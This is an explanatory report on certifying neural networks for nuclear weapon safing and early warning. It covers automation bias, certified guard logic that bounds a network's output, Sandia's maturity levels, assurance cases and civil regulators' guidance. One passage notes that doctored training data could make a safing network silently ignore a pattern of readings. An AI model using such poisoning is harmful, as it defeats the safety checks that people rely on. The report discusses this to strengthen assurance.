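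Time helps people check advice, although perhaps less than expected. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. Wrong AI advice overturned an initially correct answer 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

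General Cotton, the former head of Strategic Command, argued that AI could give leaders more time. He told an audience in 2024 that he would like to offer a president options within a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. Leaders benefit if they spend the saved time questioning the options, but not if everybody comes to expect an answer within minutes. Certifying the software cannot prevent that expectation. A procedure could reserve time for a check, but missile flight time limits how much.

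Training needs to cover the failures of the particular tool. Planted errors still misled the doctors after 20 hours of instruction, and Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a little general knowledge may even do harm. Realistic drills would be better, and they would also supply the missing evidence. To show with 95% confidence that officers reject at least 99% of false alarms, testers would need to see them reject 299 in a row. Twenty-five crews, each facing one simulated false alarm a month, could supply that many in a year.

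The drills would also have to include simulated attacks. Crews who saw only false alarms would learn to reject every alarm, which would earn them a perfect score in the drills but lead them to reject a warning of a real attack.

Practice without the tool matters because skills can fade. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined four Polish clinics that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the software found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

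A warning centre could hide the network's output during some shifts while the network kept running. Crews would keep their skills, and supervisors could later compare the crews' judgements with the network's output. But if the network is better at recognising attacks, the country would be slightly less well protected during those shifts.

### Certified logic that limits the output

All these safeguards still rely on a person to catch the network's mistakes. A stronger restriction uses conventional software that reviewers have certified to keep the network's output within safe limits. This suits automatic functions better than advice does. The Air Force treats the human intent behind a safing command as implicit, so the weapon system may send one without human approval. If the safing network could only warn the crew, their reaction time would delay a command that should go out at once.

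For a yes-or-no output, the limit can be a single logical operation. If the computer sends a safing command when *either* the network or the conventional threshold checks call for one, the network can add commands but never block one. A network involved in prearming would need the opposite arrangement, with the computer sending the command only if both crew members have consented *and* the network's output permits it. The network could then prevent a prearm command but never cause one. In both cases, a reviewer can verify the limit by reading one line of code, whatever the network's weights are.

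Numerical outputs need a permitted range. Suppose reviewers have certified that an aircraft's inertial navigation is never more than 200 metres off, and a network uses radar images to estimate the position more precisely. A short program accepts the network's estimate only if it lies within 200 metres of the inertial one. The true position and any accepted estimate are then both within 200 metres of the inertial estimate, so they can't be more than 400 metres apart. If the weapon system can safely tolerate an error of 400 metres, reviewers don't have to certify the network's accuracy. The network might normally reduce the error to 10 metres, but using it doubles the worst-case error.

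*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes a version of this approach for systems that change over time. A complex program controls the system while a simple, well-verified one stands by. A monitor keeps checking whether the simple program could still return the system to safety, and switches control to it before it loses that ability. Sha was writing about conventional software, but engineers have since applied the idea to learned controllers.

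Air Force airworthiness officials have suggested a similar direction without specifying a design. *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (U.S. Air Force, 2022) advises that neural networks typically do not meet all the verification expectations for safety-critical aircraft software, and that programs that want to use them may have to develop "specific architectures" and tailored standards. The advice concerns airworthiness and is not a nuclear surety criterion.

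For the approach to work on a critical signal path, several conditions have to hold:

- Engineers can state the safe limits in advance.
- The certified logic gets its data from a source that the network cannot influence.
- A safe fallback exists, and there is time to use it.
- The network cannot alter the certified logic or its memory.

The last condition is fairly easy to meet. The Department of the Air Force suggests putting software components on separate single-core processors, or using an operating system that strictly separates their memory. It warns that the cores of one processor generally share memory, so giving the network its own core would not be enough.

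Stating the limits is harder. In the navigation example, they come from the physics of the inertial unit. For safing, engineers can state limits only for the faults they anticipated, so the certificate can guarantee that the network will do no harm but not that it will help.

Early warning satisfies almost none of the conditions. Blocking every satellite alert until a radar confirmed it would give up the extra warning time that satellites provide. Letting the network add alerts but not suppress them would protect against missed attacks but increase the number of false alerts. A missed attack or a false alert could be catastrophic, and no simple program can tell which mistake the network is making, so the officer still has to judge whether the network is right.

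## Judging the evidence as a whole: Sandia's maturity levels and assurance cases

A sponsor seeking a deviation for the safing network could offer bench tests, a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, mathematical proofs, and a certified line of code that stops the network from blocking a command. Each supports a different claim, and they do not combine into a single number, so the Safety Center would have to decide whether together they justify a certificate.

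One way to judge the evidence as a whole is to grade each kind and compare the grades with what the decision requires, as Sandia does for computer simulations. Another is to write an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. Neither method is a surety criterion for learned components.

### Sandia's scale for simulations

Weapon engineers rely on simulation for conditions they cannot test. In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007) proposed a scale, the PCMM, for judging the work behind a simulation. They rejected claims they had heard from colleagues that more detailed physics is enough to improve a simulation's predictions and that a good enough scientist makes any simulation trustworthy.

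Suppose engineers simulate a fire around a sealed box of electronics to predict how hot a switch inside will get. Assessors would grade six elements:

| Element | What assessors would look at |
|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Whether the model includes the bolts and gaps that affect how heat travels |
| Physics and material models | Whether the equations suit a fire, and how far they extrapolate beyond measured conditions |
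| Code verification | Whether the program implements the equations correctly |
| Solution verification | How large the numerical errors are, and whether somebody entered a wrong value |
| Validation | Whether predictions match experiments, and whether the experiments resemble the fire in question |
| Uncertainty quantification | What could make the prediction wrong, and by how much |

Each element gets a level from 0 to 3. At level 0, engineers rely mostly on personal judgement. Level 1 involves some informal assessment and internal review, while level 2 involves some formal assessment and external review. At level 3, the assessment is formal, and independent outsiders review essentially all of it.

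The level required depends on how serious the decision is and how much it relies on the simulation. Acquesta (2024), in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, a presentation from Sandia, shows how the requirements for uncertainty increase:

| Level | Kind of decision | What engineers do about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low consequence, such as a scoping study | Use judgement and fixed inputs |
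| 1 | Moderate consequence, such as design support | Carry uncertainties through the calculation without separating random variation from lack of knowledge |
| 2 | High consequence, such as support for qualifying a part | Separate the two, test sensitivity to most inputs, estimate numerical errors and get some peer review |
| 3 | High consequence and based on the simulation, such as certification | Treat both comprehensively, show that numerical errors are small, make no significant assumptions and get independent review |

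In the fire example, suppose the switch fails above 200°C. A level 0 study might consist of one run that predicts 180°C and an engineer's opinion that the margin is adequate. For level 1, engineers might vary the wind and the insulation's heat conductivity together and find that the switch overheats in 4.5% of runs.

That figure combines the effect of wind, which varies from fire to fire, with uncertainty about the insulation's conductivity, which has one true value that nobody has measured well. At level 2, engineers might find that the switch overheats in 1% of fires if the conductivity is low and in 8% if it is high. They could measure the insulation to find out which figure is closer, but the wind would still vary. For level 3, they would also look for sources of uncertainty they had missed and have outsiders check the work.

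A study can reach a high maturity level and still find that the switch fails in 8% of fires, so a high level does not mean that the switch is safe. Oberkampf and colleagues state that the scale does not measure whether the predictions or the hardware meet any requirement, and a certifier would therefore still need a pass mark.

Averaging the levels can also mislead. Five elements at level 3 and validation at level 0 give an average of 2.5, even though nobody has properly compared the simulation with reality. Oberkampf and colleagues recommend against combining the scores, but they know that managers will ask for a summary. As a compromise, they recommend always reporting the minimum and maximum along with the average.

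The grades depend on the people who give them. In *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues call the PCMM an expert elicitation tool, a structured way to collect expert opinion. They report that Sandia has used it mainly for physics simulations that support nuclear weapons. In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, Swiler and Knupp suggest setting a target level for each application and using the gap between the target and achieved levels to decide where to spend money and effort. Making those decisions requires less agreement about the exact grades than certification would.

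### Adapting the scale to machine learning

*Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2021) describes a Sandia project that used electrical waveforms from non-destructive tests to improve stockpile surveillance. Guided by the PCMM, the team wanted to separate unavoidable measurement noise from errors that more data or a better model could reduce.

The original elements do not fit such work well. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) considers the PCMM mainly applicable to 3D models, and a network that classifies waveforms has no geometry to check. Acquesta therefore replaced several elements. Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* puts a similar list in the form of questions, which the last column paraphrases:

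| Simulation | Machine learning | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric fidelity | Data representation | Do the data represent the relevant population? |
| Physics models | Domain awareness | What must the model preserve, and does it? |
| Code and solution verification | Code/solution evaluation | Is the software of good quality? |
| No equivalent | Explainability | Can the people who use the results understand them? |
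| Validation | Validation | Do predictions match real data that the developers did not use in training? |
| Uncertainty quantification | Uncertainty quantification | Which uncertainties can engineers reduce, and which will remain? |

Acquesta considers validation and uncertainty quantification the easiest to transfer. Code/solution evaluation is one of the hardest to define because a network, unlike a simulation, does not start from equations. Engineers who simulate heat flow can run their program on a simple problem with a known exact answer and check that the error shrinks as the grid gets finer. The safing network's 161 parameters have no equation to satisfy, so software checks can show only that the program does the arithmetic correctly.

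A theorem shows that a large enough network can approximate any function in a very broad class as closely as anyone likes, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the weights to do so. Acquesta warns that training can get stuck on a set of weights that no small change improves, even though a much better set exists.

Machine-learning developers often use "validation data" to tune a network, whereas simulation engineers use "validation" to mean comparing a model with reality after calibrating it. An assessor who missed this difference could give a network credit for passing a test on data that had been used to tune it.

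### An epidemic model with a network inside

Acquesta uses an epidemic model to illustrate the difficulties. Conventional equations describe how people become infected and recover, but they leave out factors such as changing quarantine measures. A neural network can learn the missing part from case numbers, and researchers have done this with COVID-19 data from countries including Spain and Italy.

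Suppose 1,000 people are infected early in an outbreak. Each infects 0.3 others a day on average, and a tenth of them recover each day, so the equations predict that the number of infected people will rise by 200 in a day. It actually rises by only 50. The network can account for the difference by learning a quarantine rate that removes another 15% of infected people each day.

The early case numbers would fit equally well if each person infected only 0.15 others a day and quarantine did nothing, so a close match with them cannot show which explanation is right. If the government lifts the quarantine, the first explanation predicts that daily growth will return to 200, while the explanation in which quarantine did nothing predicts that it will stay at 50.

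Adding a network can therefore correct an error in the equations while introducing new uncertainties. Acquesta lists the sources of uncertainty as the equations' parameters, the network's weights, structure and numerical errors, and anything the combined model still leaves out. Engineers would have to account for all of these together. A network that corrected a simulation of a warhead in a fire would raise the same problem, and it would have far fewer real cases to train on.

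### Grading explanations

Explainability is new to the scale, so Sandia had to invent its levels. Goode, Acquesta and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations*, proposed a set in August 2024:

| Level | Explanations | Why use a black box? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No answer needed | Judgement only |
| 1 | Some | A partial answer | Informal, internal |
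| 2 | Explanations of single outputs and of the whole model, with an assessment of both | An answer | Formal, by an independent team inside the institution |
| 3 | The same, done comprehensively | A rigorous answer | Independent, from outside the institution |

The question about black boxes would be useful in a surety review. A sponsor could answer it for the safing network by identifying the faults that readable rules would miss.

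The rest would be harder to apply. An explanation only approximates the network, so assessors have to judge whether it is accurate. Goode and colleagues acknowledge that no agreed standards for explainability exist yet. Level 3 also allows no significant assumptions about whether the model has learned scientifically reasonable relationships, and it is unclear what evidence would make such assumptions unnecessary for a large network.

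Sandia's assessors check whether developers have met each requirement, without prescribing a method. This lets them accept better techniques as researchers develop them, but different assessors might accept different evidence for the same level.

### Sandia's certification goal

In the 2024 presentation, Acquesta described a five-year goal of moving "towards a trusted AI certification process", but gave no completion date and did not define the certificate. The presentation covers both sensor-driven systems and scientific models, but Acquesta said the credibility work transfers most naturally to scientific models.

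Such a certificate would not necessarily satisfy nuclear surety. The adapted scale grades models that help engineers make decisions, and "certification", an example of a level 3 decision in the original PCMM, refers to a decision that relies on a simulation. A learned model that predicts temperatures in a fire could affect surety indirectly, by supporting a claim about a switch, but it would not run inside the weapon or handle a critical signal. None of the six elements specifically covers sabotage, which an NSCCA must cover.

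*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), by other Sandia engineers, proposes a red-team assessment of a network's performance, its supporting computers, and its resistance to attack. The assessors need the training and evaluation data to judge performance properly, so they rate access to both as critical and documentation as only of medium importance. They finish by reporting the risks, including anything they could not assess. The report would help a certifier, but the method does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

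In March 2025, Goode, Acquesta and colleagues still described their maturity levels as proposed and said they wanted to develop new ways of assessing explanations (*Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability*). *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025), which has a Sandia lead author, found that good practice had lagged behind the field's growth. In a talk on a framework for the same problem, Barba (2025) described 16 recommendations covering problem definition, verification, validation and continuing work on credibility.

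It is unclear whether Sandia still has the certification goal. A February 2026 copy of Sandia National Laboratories' *Artificial Intelligence at Sandia* mentions groundbreaking work in "trusted AI", while a nearly identical June copy says "secure AI". The two copies come from different web addresses, so the difference may not reflect a change of policy. In May 2026 Sandia was still promoting "trusted AI" at a Washington exhibition, according to *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (Sandia Lab News, 2026).

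Sandia News' *AI and Computing* reports a laboratory-wide AI vision and governance arrangements but does not mention a certification process. Sandia may be working on one without publishing it. It also faces pressure to move quickly. Chrisma Jackson, a director in nuclear deterrence, said that "not taking a risk is a risk" at an internal AI summit, according to Sandia Lab News.

### Writing the argument down

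A table of grades does not show how one piece of evidence depends on another. An assurance case does. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones, and breaks those down further until evidence can support each directly. Suppose a sponsor wants to claim that the safing network and the conventional threshold checks together miss no more than one fault in a million. The case might rest on four claims:

- The checks miss no more than one fault in 1,000. The evidence is a code review and tests.
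- The network cannot block a command from the checks. The evidence is one line of reviewed code and separate memory.
- The network misses no more than one in 1,000 of the faults that get past the checks. The evidence is about 3,000 bench trials without a miss.
- The faults on the bench resemble those in service. The evidence is engineering judgement.

Writing the argument this way makes it easy to see that the fourth claim is the weak point. It has the least support, and the third claim is worth little if the fourth is false. A grading table might record good testing and moderate data quality without showing that the test result depends on the data.

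Small doubts about the claims in the case also add up quickly. If an assessor is 99% sure of each of the four claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 4%. A cautious assessor would then find it hard to accept one in a million as an upper limit on the failure rate, because the rate might be much higher if a claim is false. Reviewers of conventional code have doubts too, but unlike a sponsor seeking a deviation, they don't have to quantify them.

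Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers need to understand any critical component almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. Under their "dependability" approach, designers trust the learned component as little as possible and put conventionally engineered guards around it. The alternative, which they call "trustworthiness", is to claim some assurance for the component itself based on how developers built, analysed or tested it.

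The example case uses both. The guarantee that the network cannot block a command does not depend on trusting the network, but the evidence from the bench trials does. A strict dependability case would give the network no credit, so the sponsor could claim only the miss rate of the checks alone, one fault in 1,000, even though the network might well make the weapon safer.

Bloomfield and Rushby also divide verification into three tasks. Engineers must show that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that anything in the program not derived from a requirement does no unacceptable harm. The third property, which they call "innocuity", closely resembles the NSCCA rule that a system perform authorised functions "and nothing else". Showing innocuity in conventional software might mean checking the unused parts of a mathematics library. In a neural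 network, engineers cannot usually separate the weights that serve a requirement from those that do something else.

Guards work best when they do not need machine learning to understand their surroundings. A conventional navigation system can tell whether a drone has left its permitted airspace, but a guard for a self-driving car may need to recognise pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber test car detected a woman walking a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, it classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Because the classification kept changing, the car never predicted her path correctly, and it killed her. An early-warning system that combined several learned classifiers could fail in a similar way, even if one of them had detected the missile.

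Designers can sometimes change the task to make a guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, so that it no longer needs sophisticated perception. In a weapon system, a few extra sensors might let a simple threshold check catch a fault that would otherwise take a neural network to detect.

### What civil regulators might require

Civil aviation is closest to the safing network in the type of software it considers. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, wrote for NASA to inform the US aviation regulator. They concentrate on networks that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. The evidence they recommend covers the whole process:

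- **Requirements.** Developers state what the component must do, its safety constraints and its operating domain. Every requirement should refer to at least one quantity in the domain, such as a voltage, and every quantity should appear in at least one requirement.
- **Data.** The examples should be accurate, relevant, complete and representative of real use. The test data must be independent of the training data.
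- **Performance.** Developers measure it during training, after training, and again after converting the network into the program that will run on the aircraft.
- **Integration.** Engineers verify the network inside its component, and the component inside the larger system.

The third measurement fills a gap in the surety rules. The Air Force's bit-for-bit comparison shows that the delivered file matches the reviewed source, but not that the C program behaves like the network the developers trained. Running the program and the network on the same test data would help show that nothing went wrong in the conversion.

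Faults are so rare that a network trained on representative data could learn to answer "healthy" nearly every time. Developers might instead train on equal numbers of healthy and faulty sets, which Agogino and colleagues call biased but sometimes desirable. A certifier would have to check that the developers did not also use this artificial mix to estimate how often the network will fail in service.

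Agogino and colleagues also suggest using written requirements to check the data. Suppose the network must send a safing command if the voltage exceeds 32 volts or the temperature exceeds 90°C. The data should then include cases where only the voltage exceeds its limit and cases where only the temperature does. A developer can automate this check, but only for requirements that can be written precisely.

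The recommendations leave two important problems open. For tasks such as recognising objects, developers cannot easily trace requirements to the data that determine the network's behaviour. Performance measures, which usually average errors, are also hard to translate into safety objectives. The recommendations do not specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk.

Britain's civil nuclear industry instead justifies computer-based systems in two parts. The developer demonstrates excellent work at every stage, and independent assessors examine whether the result is fit for purpose. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, finds both parts difficult to apply to AI. Developers have little settled good practice to follow, and assessors often have to treat the trained model as a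 black box.

Adelard thinks that in many cases no amount of testing is likely to give as much confidence in an AI component as engineers expect to have in conventional software. Correcting a known error is also risky, because retraining can change the component's behaviour on every input. Adelard therefore recommends assessing the whole system, including its operators, and looking for uses where the wider system can tolerate the AI's uncertain reliability.

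The Canadian, British and American civil nuclear regulators discuss similar choices in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which they stress is neither a requirement nor guidance. They advise using the simplest suitable technology, because engineers can analyse more of the ways it might fail. They accept that AI failures may be tolerable when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, as when a robot handles hazardous material in place of a worker. For some other uses, failure could be so serious that AI would be very hard to justify.

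Software that seems harmless can still create risks in other systems. The regulators imagine an AI tool that recommends less maintenance for a reactor's turbine. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often and places extra demands on the reactor's safety systems. Maintenance software for a nuclear weapon could cause a similar problem if longer gaps between inspections led to more faults.

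### Which requirements could carry over

A surety office could adopt several of these ideas with little change. Others depend on conditions that nuclear weapons do not meet:

| Civil practice | Use in nuclear surety |
|---|---|
| Choose the simplest suitable technology (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) | Could carry over directly |
| Show that extra functions do no harm (Bloomfield and Rushby) | Already part of an NSCCA, but hard to satisfy for a network |
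| Keep test data independent and repeat tests after conversion (Agogino and colleagues) | Could carry over directly |
| Combine good development with independent assessment (Adelard) | Fits existing practice, but assessors would need new methods |
| Judge performance by average error (Agogino and colleagues) | Would need separate limits for dangerous errors and deliberate attacks |
| Accept failures when the benefits outweigh them (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) | Suitable only where a failure cannot endanger surety |
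| Build confidence through service experience (Bloomfield and Rushby) | Limited to conditions that occur regularly in peacetime |

Service experience partly explains how aviation can justify such low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a system that must avoid dangerous failures for a billion hours over the life of an aircraft fleet. In its first year, the fleet might fly only 100,000 hours. If engineers already have strong reasons to think the software is free of dangerous faults, 10,000 failure-free hours of testing can support confidence in that first year. Ten copies running at once could complete the tests in about six weeks. Each year's flights then provide evidence for the next.

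A learned component may not qualify to start this process, because the calculation depends on strong prior confidence from conventional assurance. Nuclear weapon equipment that spends years on alert can also provide useful evidence that inadvertent commands are rare in normal conditions, but peaceful years provide almost no evidence about fires, crashes or wartime jamming. Waiting for enough accidents to provide that evidence would defeat the purpose of certification.

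Civil systems may also have a safer way to fail. Adelard gives the example of facial recognition that errs towards denying access. At a nuclear weapon storage site, that bias would raise the Always/Never problem.

### A persuasive case can still be wrong

People who write assurance cases usually want approval and start from the conclusion that the system is safe, so they naturally collect evidence that supports that conclusion. Better organisation may make this weakness worse, because reviewers may check each step of a tidy argument without noticing what it leaves out.

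The Soviet satellite system that raised the false alarm of 1983 shows how this can happen. An assurance case for the system's protection against reflected sunlight could have included calculations for every step, but it would still have been wrong if it left out reflections from high clouds.

The four-part case for the safing network has a similar gap, because it does not mention sabotage. Somebody could doctor the training data so that the network ignores one unusual pattern of readings. The network could still pass all 3,000 trials, the conventional checks might also miss that pattern, and nothing in the case's layout would alert a reviewer.

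Bloomfield and Rushby respond by setting a higher standard for the argument. They want a strong case to rest on established theories and to be "indefeasible", which roughly means that no new information should be able to overturn it. They also want people to examine the case by arguing against it. For a surety review, an independent team could write a case that the network is unsafe, and the sponsor would have to answer each point with evidence.

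A written argument lets these critics attack a particular claim and see which others depend on it. Without a written case, the argument still exists, but perhaps only in the minds of the people who approve the system. Conventional paperwork can also mislead, as the trace for the 32-volt requirement did by being complete but uninformative.

The critics can still raise only the doubts that occur to them. They can settle the claim that the network cannot block a command by reading one line of code and checking that the memory is separate. But when they test the claim that bench faults resemble real ones, there are always other faults that nobody has proposed. A certifier would have to decide when the critics had looked hard enough, and neither Sandia's levels nor the civil recommendations give a rule for that.
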